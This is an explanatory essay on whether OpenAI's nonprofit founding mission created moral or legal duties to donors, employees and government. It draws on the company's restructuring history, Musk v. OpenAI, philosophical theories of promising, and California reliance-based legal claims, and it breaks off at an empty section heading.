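# Reliance by donors, employees and governments on the founding missions of AI labs

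## OpenAI's founding mission and what people gave because of it

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a charity. Its founders, who included Elon Musk, Sam Altman (now its chief executive), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, announced that they would develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity, free of any need to make money. A lab's founding mission is the purpose it declares when it starts, in its legal papers, its announcements or a charter. While OpenAI's founding mission stood, donors gave about $130 million, researchers took jobs, and the US government exempted the organisation from tax. The business is now a for-profit company looking for investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Some early supporters say they gave to something else, and Musk sued on that ground in *Musk v. OpenAI*. He lost in May 2026, after the jury deliberated for less than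 two hours. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) point out that the jury decided only that he had sued too late.

Complaints of this kind rest on reliance, which means acting on another's word or conduct in a way one would not otherwise have acted. A researcher has relied on a lab's nonprofit status if she turned down a better-paid job because of it, but not if she would have joined the lab anyway, however much she liked the mission. Reliance is detrimental if the person is worse off when the other side does not keep its word. The detriment is clear for someone who gave up salary, but harder to identify for donors, who never expected their money back. Their loss has to lie in the purpose the money ended up serving.

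Someone has a moral claim on OpenAI if OpenAI owes them something, perhaps an explanation, perhaps much more, whether or not a court can order it. An enforceable claim needs a rule of law that covers the case, a claimant with standing (the legal right to bring that particular claim) and a suit filed in time. Musk lost because he filed too late, which doesn't settle whether OpenAI owes him anything morally. Legal enforcement also doesn't always require reliance, since a state attorney general can hold a charity to its purpose without proving that any donor cared about it.

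### What a charity may do with its assets

A US charity has no owners. It is usually a corporation, but nobody holds shares in it or has a right to its profits. It may charge for what it does, pay its staff well and own a business outright. To qualify for tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, it may not let its earnings or assets flow to insiders, or serve private interests more than incidentally. The exemption frees it from federal income tax, and donors can deduct what they give. Donors and taxpayers have therefore in effect paid for the charity's assets, on the understanding that they would be used for the public's benefit.

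A charity can still sell its assets to a private company if the buyer pays fair value, and the proceeds then stay with the charity. Disputes over a charity's restructuring therefore tend to become disputes about price or, when the asset is control of something important, about whether any price would be enough.

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, so the state attorney general is mainly responsible for holding them to its purpose. OpenAI answers to two attorneys general because its founders incorporated it in Delaware and it works in California. California requires most charities that hold assets or do business there to register with its attorney general within thirty days of first receiving assets. OpenAI (2017) used the state's registration form under its legal name, OpenAI, Inc. Below, "the OpenAI nonprofit" refers to that corporation, which is now the OpenAI Foundation.

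### What the founders put in writing

The OpenAI nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015, states that the corporation was organised "exclusively for charitable and/or educational purposes", according to the fact-checking site Lenz, which quotes it from a court exhibit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gives a fuller account in the ruling that sent Musk's main claims to trial, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (the January 2026 order). She writes that the corporation's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology would benefit the public, OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit", and the corporation was not organised "for the private gain of any person". The bar on private gain is unqualified, whereas OpenAI committed only to "seek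 to" open source its technology.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, does not appear in that purpose clause. The sentence now known as OpenAI's mission, about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", came later, so a donor in 2016 gave under the older wording. The newer sentence was in the articles of incorporation by April 2025, according to the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025).

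Three days after the certificate, OpenAI (2015) publicly introduced itself as a nonprofit whose goal was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. The announcement was partly a recruiting pitch. The founders wrote that they believed the goal and the structure were right, and added, "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." An early OpenAI mission page, saved by the funder Open Philanthropy, similarly described the organization's 60 full-time staff as working towards the mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain".

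The announcement also named nine backers, including Musk and Altman, who had together committed $1 billion. OpenAI received far less than that. The online encyclopedia EncycloReader puts contributions up to 2019 at about $130 million, and Not for Private Gain gives a figure of $130.5 million.

OpenAI was more specific with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that in 2016 OpenAI told the agency that sharing research with the public was central to its mission and that it would release software under open source licences. OpenAI also wrote that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops".

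Charities restate their mission in their yearly tax filings, and OpenAI's wording changed over time. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's filings for 2016 and 2017 included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The programmer Simon Willison compared the versions and found that OpenAI cut this in 2018. The phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return was still there in 2021, two years after OpenAI set up a company to earn returns for investors.

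The Charter of April 2018 is a different sort of document. In it OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and made four kinds of commitment:

- It would use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and would avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The best-known sentence belongs here: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." (A fiduciary duty is the duty of someone who manages another's affairs to put that other person first.)
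- It would do the research needed to make AGI safe. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.
- It would stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the view that safety advocacy alone would not be enough.
- It would cooperate with other institutions and provide public goods, though it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

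The Charter does not commit OpenAI to remaining a nonprofit or open-sourcing its models. In it, OpenAI says it expects the mission to take "substantial resources". Murray and Andhov list open source among the promises of OpenAI's "charter", but that promise comes from the 2015 documents, and the 2018 Charter suggests the opposite. This matters for reliance because someone who gave or joined in 2016 could cite promises about OpenAI's legal form and openness, while someone who relied only on the Charter could cite promises about conduct and purpose.

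### From charity to for-profit company

By 2017 the founders had come to think that AGI would need more capital than donations could raise. Musk left the board in February 2018, and on 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors and staff could earn a capped return. Murray and Andhov put the cap at 100 times the initial investment, with anything further going to the nonprofit. According to the January 2026 order, the caps totaled "north of $250 billion", and investors and staff had to receive that much before the nonprofit shared in what was left.

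Not for Private Gain quotes the safeguards that OpenAI announced for the new company in 2019. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

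OpenAI then transferred all its employees to the for-profit side, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed, as an OpenAI representative testified in the lawsuit. Three years earlier, OpenAI had told the IRS that it meant to keep what it developed. Arguably, the nonprofit still owned the property indirectly, through a subsidiary it controlled, but a company with private investors was now using the research that donations had paid for.

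Microsoft was the largest of them. Gonzalez Rogers sets out the terms of its main investments:

| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could take out | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

If those yearly increases compound, the last cap doubles in about four years, so it is rather loose. The 2019 deal also made Microsoft the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to both OpenAI entities and gave it an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one model, which OpenAI could not open-source during that year. The 2023 money went into OpenAI Global, LLC, which had replaced the LP. Microsoft added $750 million in late 2024.

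In February 2022 Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft that aimed, in part, to take the nonprofit out of "formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". The risk is that, under charity law, a charity whose main activity enriches investors may lose its tax exemption. Yet in May 2023 he told Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused on" its long-term mission, and listed the nonprofit's control first among the reasons. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used that control to dismiss Altman because it had lost confidence in his candour. He was back within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, and a new board took over. Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests overrode the mechanism meant to keep OpenAI to its mission.

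In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would hold shares in it and spend money on health care, education and science. On 17 April 2025 a group of legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Their central argument in Not for Private Gain was that no sum of money could serve the charitable purpose as well as control over a leading AI company does.

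OpenAI conceded on control less than three weeks later, announcing on 5 May that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain (2025) acknowledged that this "might be a step in the right direction" and asked for details. In September OpenAI put the nonprofit's future stake at more than $100 billion.

OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. At closing, the OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent (worth about $130 billion), Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. It also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more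 than tenfold after fifteen years.

The caps are gone, and whether the nonprofit benefits depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps added up to C dollars and the business eventually pays out V dollars. Under the old terms, the nonprofit received nothing until V passed C, and then received V − C. Under the new terms, it receives 0.26V from the first dollar, leaving aside the warrant and later share issues. The old terms pay more once V exceeds C/0.74, or about 1.35 times the caps. With caps of $250 billion, that point comes at around $340 billion. So the nonprofit gave up most of its share in the case of extreme success, which was the case the founders had in mind when they set OpenAI up. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made much the same complaint and argued that a fair exchange would have left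 the nonprofit with over half the shares. OpenAI responds by pointing to the warrant, which would restore part of that upside.

The Foundation's control over the company is also in doubt, because seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board at the start and so were largely overseeing themselves. A second director was due to leave the company's board within a year and remain only on the Foundation's. The *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) does require the company's directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Murray and Andhov still describe the outcome as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

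### OpenAI in December 2026

OpenAI has not yet listed on a stock market, but it filed confidentially to do so in June 2026, when CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its valuation at $852 billion. The company warned in its statement that "it may be a while" (Fox Business, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By September Altman had ruled out listing in 2026. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports an interview in which he said it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" given "everything happening with safety".

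OpenAI has found it harder to raise money than it hoped. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and is seeking up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more it outlined in September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion of the $20 billion by 2 December. As OpenAI issues new shares, the ownership percentages from October 2025 will fall for existing holders who do not buy any.

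The Foundation entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. Those figures come from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. OpenAI can fairly say that the charity its donors supported has become the largest in the country by estimated assets, but that may not satisfy a donor who wanted a nonprofit laboratory that published its work.

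The Charter's promises have weakened as well. OpenAI published a new set of principles in April 2026, which an article on index.vn describes as a shift from commitments OpenAI made for itself to suggestions for the whole industry. Demystify's blog post *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* notes that the new text omits both the promise to stop competing and the sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity.

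### Who gave what

People can rely only on statements made before they act, so the promises each group could have relied on depend on when it acted. Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and September 2020, starting before the Charter was published and ending after the capped-profit company was created. Employees have joined at every stage, under different promises. The government's reliance was partly formal, since the IRS granted an exemption based on an application, and partly informal, since legislators chose whom to trust. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) introduced OpenAI to a House subcommittee as a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company" and offered its members the newly published Charter.

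| Group | What it gave | To whom | When | Statements it could have relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | About $130 million, including Musk's gifts | The OpenAI nonprofit, in part through intermediary charities | Mostly 2016 to 2019; Musk until September 2020 | The certificate and announcement of December 2015; for later gifts, also the 2018 Charter |
| Employees | Their work | The OpenAI nonprofit until 2019, then the for-profit companies under it | From December 2015 | The 2015 announcement and early mission page; from 2018 the Charter; from 2019 the safeguards around OpenAI LP |
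| Governments | Tax exemption, and a degree of trust | The OpenAI nonprofit; in matters of trust, OpenAI as a whole | Exemption after the 2016 application; hearings in April 2018 and May 2023 | The 2016 statements to the IRS and the yearly filings; the testimony of Clark and of Altman |

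## How relying on someone's word can create a moral duty

Much of what OpenAI's early supporters could have relied on was a statement of what the founders intended to do and why they thought it right, not a promise to anyone in particular. People often change their intentions, and they usually owe nobody anything when they do. A man who tells his neighbour he plans to repaint his house can still decide not to. Anyone who thinks OpenAI owes its early supporters something needs to explain why their case is different.

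In chapter 7 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that people can acquire duties by creating expectations in others, even when they have promised nothing. He counts an act as wrong if it would break rules that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a rule, he compares the burden of following it with the burden on others of doing without it.

### Scanlon's four principles

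Suppose the founder of a lab wants to hire a researcher and tells her that the lab will publish its work.

Principle M (for manipulation), quoted in full in *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee, 2010), forbids a founder to deceive a recruit into joining his lab by telling her it will publish its work. He breaks the principle if he has no intention of publishing and can foresee that she will lose a lot, and if she wants the lab to publish, thinks it won't unless she joins, and would turn the job down without his assurance. A founder who meant what he said doesn't break the principle, whatever he does later.

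Principle D (due care) requires the founder to take care not to give her a reasonable but false expectation about what he will do, if he has good reason to believe that she would suffer a significant loss by relying on it. Even a sincere founder can break this principle through carelessness, for example by never checking whether the lab could afford to publish.

Under Principle L (loss prevention), if the founder deliberately or negligently created the expectation and has good reason to believe she will suffer a significant loss if the lab doesn't publish, he must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. He can warn her in time or compensate her instead of publishing, according to Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes on the chapter.

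Under Principle F (fidelity), he has to do what he led her to expect. It applies if:

1. The founder deliberately leads the researcher to expect that the lab will publish unless she agrees that it needn't.
2. He knows that she wants to be sure of this.
3. He is trying to make her sure, and has good reason to think he has succeeded.
4. She knows all this about him.
5. He wants her to know it, and knows that she does.
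6. She knows that too.

The lab must then publish, unless she releases the founder from his word or he has a special justification. *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises* (Thomsen 2011) quotes a later version in which Scanlon added that the speaker must be free of objectionable constraint and able to understand his situation.

Principle F can apply even if the researcher has nothing to lose. In Scanlon's example, a man asks someone who knows an embarrassing story about him to promise not to tell it. He would have done nothing differently without the promise, yet he has a complaint if the other person tells the story. Scanlon argues that people value assurance in its own right. They want peace of mind, but mostly they want what was promised to happen. In Thomsen's example, a mother asks her son to promise to look after his younger brother abroad. She wants to stop worrying,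 but above all she wants the younger boy to be safe.

A speaker can avoid an obligation under Principle F by adding that he may change his mind, and Scanlon's argument for the principle depends on how easy this is. The words "seek to" in OpenAI's early commitment to open source work a little like that qualification.

A mission statement on a website fits Principle F badly. The founders can guess that some readers want assurance, but they don't know which ones, and may never learn that a particular reader has taken the statement seriously. A donor who asks the chief executive about the mission before giving comes much closer to meeting its six conditions. Most people who relied on a founding mission probably have a better case under Principle L, which a warning can be enough to satisfy.

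### Why promises bind at all

Scanlon bases the duty on the expectations a speaker creates, but many philosophers disagree. David Hume found it mysterious that anyone could create a duty just by willing it, and compared promising to transubstantiation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that, for Hume, promises make no sense until a society has a convention of making and keeping them. He thought people see that they all gain from the convention, and then come to feel that keeping one's word is morally right.

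John Rawls based the duty to keep promises on fairness. Someone who voluntarily takes the benefits of a just practice must follow its rules, so a person who makes promises and breaks them is free-riding on everyone who keeps theirs. On this view, a charity that raises money for a mission and then abandons that mission takes advantage of the trust that other charities have earned, so those charities, as well as the donors, have a complaint.

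Scanlon objects that this view misidentifies the victim, since a broken promise mainly wrongs the person it was made to. He also doubts that promising needs a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his case of two strangers from different societies on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's hunting weapon at his feet. Scanlon thinks they can bind themselves to throw the weapons back, even though they share no institutions. Van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, adds that if the duty depends on an existing practice, the people who kept the first promises had no duty to keep them, and the practice grew out of their mistake.

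Joseph Raz and David Owens hold that people have the power to bind themselves because that power is valuable. For Raz, it gives people more control over their lives by letting them make commitments that others can rely on. He notes that the power needs a somewhat different justification when an institution holds it, which matters for a lab whose founders may leave. In *A simple theory of promising*, Owens (2006) argues that people often want the right to decide what someone else does, apart from wanting to know what that person will do, and that a promise gives them that right.

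Owens separates predictions and plans from promises. A man who hasn't decided whether to join an anti-war march tells the organiser that he will probably be there, and that it would be reasonable to keep him a seat on the coach. He must be sincere and have good grounds for what he says, and he must warn her if he changes his mind, but he doesn't have to march. If he had promised to march, warning her wouldn't release him from the promise. Owens thinks nobody can promise by accident, because a person who promises has to intend to take on the obligation and communicate that intention.

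Founding missions look a lot like a case that Owens borrows from the legal scholar Charles Fried. Someone sells a house, keeps the vacant lot next door and says he intends to build his own home there. Several years later he sells the lot to someone who builds a petrol station. Owens thinks the seller didn't necessarily wrong the buyer, provided he was sincere and reasonable and made no promise. The buyer could have asked for a binding commitment about the lot, and she may have paid less for the house because she had none. A large donor can also ask for conditions, but someone who gives $50 through a website can't.

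Patrick Atiyah and Neil MacCormick, who both came to the subject from law, made reliance central to their accounts of how such duties arise. MacCormick argued that people who knowingly get others to rely on them must not let them down. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson similarly described a promise as an invitation to rely on the speaker, meaning to plan around what he will do. Atiyah thought that a speaker is bound whenever others can reasonably take his behaviour as showing an intention to bind himself, whatever he privately intended.

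Owens replies to Atiyah with a story about a man who goes through a wedding ceremony believing that it is a rehearsal and that the woman beside him is standing in for his fiancée. Surely, Owens argues, the man doesn't have to give up his fiancée. That seems right, but the man made an innocent mistake and gained nothing from it. A lab that leaves its commitments vague and raises money on the more generous reading has a weaker excuse when it says it never meant to bind itself.

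### Promises without reliance, and reliance without a duty

The man with the guilty secret is a problem for reliance theories because he has a claim even though he never relied on anything. Philosophers have found harder cases. A dying man on a desert island extracts a promise from his companion, but won't live to rely on it or be disappointed. Scanlon's "profligate pal" has broken so many promises that his friend doesn't believe the latest one, but breaking it still seems wrong. Nicholas Southwood and Daniel Friedrich try to handle such cases by arguing that the duty comes from inviting someone's trust, whether or not that person gives it.

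These cases suggest that some promises bind for reasons other than reliance. If OpenAI did promise a donor that it would remain a nonprofit, the donor doesn't need to show that the promise changed her decision. The claim of someone who received no promise depends much more on what the founders' statements led her to do.

Reliance doesn't always create a duty. Suppose a café owner opens at six every morning, and a neighbour who has noticed this gives away her coffee machine. The owner can start opening at eight without owing her anything, because he never invited her to rely on him. Reliance can also be invited but unreasonable. A donor who took "we hope to cure cancer" as a guarantee would be responsible for her own mistake.

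*Limited Assurance* (Lewinsohn 2021) gives a more difficult case. Jacob's country is at war and his father is afraid he will enlist. Instead of promising not to, Jacob gives his reasons for staying at home: he disapproves of how his country is fighting, he has shin splints, and he has fallen in love with a pacifist and plans to go to university with her. His father stops worrying. Then the relationship ends, Jacob finds boots that protect his legs, the enemy kills a friend of his, and he decides to enlist. Lewinsohn argues that Jacob owes his father no duty to stay at home, although he seems to meet all six conditions of Principle F. He tries several readings of the first condition and finds a counterexample to each. Only a requirement that Jacob actually promised would exclude every such case, but then the principle would no longer explain why promises bind.

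OpenAI's 2015 announcement resembles Jacob's speech in one way. The founders gave their reasons for choosing a nonprofit, and people who found them convincing could expect those reasons to last, but by 2017 the founders saw things differently. The cases differ in that Jacob only wanted his father to stop worrying, while OpenAI's founders were recruiting, and anyone who gave up a higher salary as a result bore a cost that Jacob's father didn't. Lewinsohn's argument is therefore good evidence that the announcement alone did not create a duty to remain a nonprofit, but it does not refute Principle L.

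### The circularity objection

The claim that only reasonable reliance creates a duty may be circular. The obvious reason it would be reasonable to rely on a speaker's word is that he has a duty to do what he said, but that duty would then have to exist before the reliance that is supposed to create it.

Kolodny and Wallace (2003) press this objection against Scanlon in *Promises and Practices Revisited*, and van Roojen sets out their argument step by step. The researcher can feel sure that the lab will publish because of Principle F only if the principle already requires the lab to publish. But the principle requires nothing of the lab until she expects it to publish, so her expectation has to come from somewhere else.

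Scanlon answers that the initial expectation rests on the more basic wrong of misleading people. If the researcher believes that the founder takes that wrong seriously, she can infer that he intends to publish, which gives her a reason to expect it before he has any duty of fidelity. Scanlon's critics reply that a sincere intention is not enough, because the founder may change his mind next year. Kolodny and Wallace therefore bring the social practice of promising back into the account as the source of the initial expectation, and use Scanlon's principle to explain why the complaint belongs to the person let down.

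Van Roojen thinks Scanlon can do without the practice. He compares promising to a puzzle that the economist Thomas Schelling set in 1960, in which two people have to meet in New York but can't communicate. Most of Schelling's respondents chose Grand Central Station, and most who also had to name a time chose noon. It makes sense to go there only if the other person will, and the other person is reasoning the same way, yet nobody thinks the choice irrational. With a promise, the ordinary expectation that people tell the truth gives the researcher a weak reason to believe the founder. Her belief gives him some reason to follow through, which gives her more reason to believe him, and so on. Both can see that this ends with her believing him and him following through, so they don't need to work through each step. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, also defends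 Scanlon against the charge of circularity, but argues that his theory needs changing because it implies that some people can't make binding promises when they clearly can.

Van Roojen's reply is persuasive as long as the listener has some independent reason to rely on what was said. People who relied on a founding mission often had a better reason than the founder's honesty. A donor to the OpenAI nonprofit in 2016 could expect charity law and two attorneys general to hold it to its purpose, so she could reasonably count on the nonprofit form without assuming that OpenAI owed her anything personally. Anyone who relied on the founders' plans for publishing had weaker grounds, mainly the founders' word and reputations.

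### A checklist for moral claims based on reliance

The arguments so far suggest five conditions for a claim that rests on reliance:

1. The statement invited reliance. The speaker meant people to act on it, or a sensible listener would have thought so.
2. The speaker could foresee that someone in the claimant's position would rely on it, in roughly the way she did.
3. Her reliance was reasonable, given any qualifications in the statement, what else she knew and how easily she could have protected herself.
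4. It cost her something. She is worse off than she would have been if she had never relied on the statement.
5. Nothing has discharged the duty.

If a claimant meets all five conditions, Principle L requires the speaker to do something about her loss. She has a claim to have the speaker do what was said only if there was also a promise, or an exchange close enough to one. If there was a promise, she doesn't need to meet the fourth condition, as the example of the man with the guilty secret shows.

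Courts use similar ideas in promissory estoppel, the rule that can make a promise binding without a contract, but they often set stricter conditions. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords limited liability for careless statements to cases where the speaker gave the statement to a known recipient for a specific purpose. The company's auditors therefore owed no duty of care to investors who had relied on its accounts when buying shares. This limit looks morally too narrow for a founding mission, which a lab publishes so that people it has never met will support it.

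### What discharges the duty

The simplest way to fulfill the duty is to do what one said one would do. A lab can also fulfill it in part. If it published for five years and then stopped, it kept its word to someone who cared only about those five years.

A warning helps only if the recipient can still act on it. If the man who decides against the march rings on Saturday morning, the organiser can give his seat to someone else. A warning doesn't help a donor if the lab has already spent her money. It can spare an employee further losses, but it doesn't recover the salary she has already given up.

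Compensation can make up for lost money, but it suits some claimants better than others. A donor who gets her gift back after ten years still doesn't have the research she wanted to fund. Spending an equal sum on the original purpose would probably come closer to what she is owed.

The person who holds the claim can also release the speaker from the duty. One donor's release doesn't cover another donor, and a lab can't release itself by a board vote. Hobbes argued that whoever can bind can also release, so a person bound only to himself isn't bound at all. By the same reasoning, a lab whose mission was only a resolution it made to itself could drop it at will.

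OpenAI's Charter states a duty to humanity, but humanity can't accept a promise or waive it, so it is hard to say who could release OpenAI from that duty. The philosopher Kyle Fruh, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that oaths can bind without being owed to anyone in particular. If the Charter was more like an oath than a promise, OpenAI may have done wrong by abandoning parts of it, even if it wronged no particular donor or employee.

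### When changed circumstances excuse

Scanlon requires people to keep their word only "in the absence of special justification". Lewinsohn's list of the kinds of case Scanlon has in mind includes emergencies, threats and promised acts that turn out to be immoral, but not an ordinary change of mind. Lewinsohn considers adding unforeseen and dramatic changes that neither side caused, such as a pandemic.

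Hobbes held that fear that the other party won't perform could void an agreement only if the fear arose from something that happened after the agreement was made. If a concern didn't stop someone from promising, it shouldn't excuse them from performing. Raz adds that a promise gives the promisor a reason to keep it and also a reason to disregard most considerations against keeping it. There would be little point in asking for a promise if it stopped binding people whenever it became hard to keep.

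OpenAI's excuse would be that by 2017 its founders believed AGI would take far more capital than donations could provide. This deserves some weight, because a nonprofit that kept its legal form but fell too far behind to influence AGI might have failed at the purpose for which people had supported it. But the founders had presented freedom from the need for financial return as a main advantage of the nonprofit. The structure was meant to withstand the pressure of a money shortage, so a shortage is an odd reason for giving it up. A need for capital could justify letting investors earn a limited return, but removing the limit later would need a separate justification.

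### A donor, an employee and an official

Suppose a nonprofit lab called Larkfield states on its website that it will remain a nonprofit and publish its research. Ada, a donor, asks the director whether she can count on this. He writes back that she can, and she gives $2 million. Ben, an engineer, receives the statement with a job offer and takes the job for $250,000 a year instead of one elsewhere for $400,000. Carla, a government official, reads the website and exempts nonprofit labs from a rule that requires AI developers to report accidents.

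Four years later Larkfield announces that in three months it will become a for-profit company and stop publishing. It has spent $1.5 million of Ada's gift on research it published, and $500,000 on research it will now keep secret.

| Condition | Ada | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield invited reliance | Yes, in reply to her question | Yes, with a job offer | Barely; the website addressed the general public |
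| Larkfield could foresee it | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| The reliance was reasonable | Yes | Yes, though he could have asked for a term in his contract | Doubtful; she could have attached conditions to the exemption |
| It had a cost | $500,000 went to research the public won't see | Up to $600,000 in salary | Four years without accident reports, at the public's expense |
| Nothing has discharged the duty | Partly discharged, by the research it published | Discharged for future years, by the warning | Largely discharged, by the warning |

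Ada has the strongest claim, although Ben may have lost more money. The director knew that she wanted to be sure and set out to make her sure, so Principle F plausibly applies and three months' notice doesn't release Larkfield from its duty. She can ask it to publish the remaining research and stay a nonprofit, and she can refuse if it offers her $500,000 instead.

Ben's loss depends on why he took the job. If he wanted to spend his working life at a nonprofit that published its research, he got four years of that and can leave before the change takes effect. If he wanted to help build something that would stay in public hands, he gave up the whole $600,000 for a purpose that Larkfield is now abandoning. Both reasons probably played a part, which would put his loss somewhere in between. Shares in the new company might cover it financially, but someone who turned down a higher salary on principle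 may not think they make things right.

Carla has the weakest claim. Larkfield didn't ask her for anything, and she can end the exemption before the three months are up. Her claim would be much stronger if the director had come to her office, pointed to the mission and asked for the exemption. Larkfield would then have invited her reliance and known exactly what she would do. It would owe the public the warning and probably also the accident reports for the four years it was exempt.

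## Legal claims that turn on reliance, and what each would pay

Few of OpenAI's early supporters had a contract saying what the lab would do in return for their help. Under California law, a supporter without one could bring five main claims: implied contract, promissory estoppel, promissory fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. Musk brought all five between February 2024 and April 2026, but before a jury was seated he had dropped every claim that would have required him to prove reliance.

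For fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment, the table follows the January 2026 order. The first two rows follow the general California rules.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Reliance required? | Usual weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied contract | An exchange on definite terms, shown by conduct; the claimant did her part; the other side broke the terms; she lost by it | No | A gift isn't an exchange, and the terms may be vague |
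| Promissory estoppel | A clear promise; reasonable and foreseeable reliance on it; a resulting loss | Yes | Mission statements seldom contain a clear promise |
| Promissory fraud | A promise the speaker didn't mean to keep, made to get someone to act; justifiable reliance; a resulting loss | Yes | Showing what the speaker intended at the time |
| Constructive fraud | A fiduciary or confidential relationship; an act, omission or concealment that breaches it; reliance; a resulting loss | Yes | Supporters rarely have such a relationship with a lab |
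| Unjust enrichment | The other side received a benefit and unjustly kept it at the claimant's expense | No | Explaining why it is unjust to keep a gift |

### The "Founding Agreement"

An implied contract is an ordinary contract whose terms are inferred from the parties' conduct. They must have agreed on something definite, and each must have given something in order to get something from the other. Neither has to prove reliance. A builder can sue a customer who won't pay, even if he would have done the job for nothing. Under promissory estoppel, reliance on a clear promise takes the place of a bargain.

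Musk first sued in San Francisco's Superior Court on 29 February 2024, claiming both breach of contract and promissory estoppel. His *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity's benefit and would open-source its technology unless safety was a reason not to. Having no signed contract, he cited OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and an email exchange in which Altman proposed that the foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

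The email is fair evidence that the founders shared a plan. The words about ownership probably help Musk most, since OpenAI moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit in 2019. The passage he quoted helps him much less on open source, or on whether the nonprofit could ever own a company. The certificate's commitment to open source is also hedged with the words "when applicable".

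A donor also has trouble showing that a gift was part of an exchange. Musk alleged that he had given money, advice and help with recruiting in return for the agreement. But US tax law generally doesn't treat a payment as a charitable contribution if the donor expects a substantial benefit back, and OpenAI later used this against him. The argument isn't decisive, because Musk wanted the benefit to go to the public, not himself.

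Musk compared himself to someone who gives to a charity that protects the Amazon rainforest, only for the charity to use the money to start a logging company. The comparison captures the moral complaint well, but a court would also need to know what the charity had promised that donor, and in what words, to enforce a contract or apply promissory estoppel.

Musk asked the court to enforce the promises or, failing that, to make OpenAI return his contributions and pay for the harm to the public. He promised to give any damages to charity. Promissory estoppel might have brought him less than he hoped, because California judges can limit the remedy to what fairness requires. In *Kajima/Ray Wilson v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (2000), a public agency had wrongly denied a contract to the lowest responsible bidder. The California Supreme Court let the bidder recover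 the cost of preparing its bid, but not its lost profits. Under that approach, Musk might have recovered his gifts, but not a share of OpenAI's growth.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers called the allegations fictitious and contrived. Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June 2024. According to OpenAI's motion for summary judgment (2025), this was the day before a hearing on whether his allegations, even if true, gave him a claim.

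### From contract to unjust enrichment

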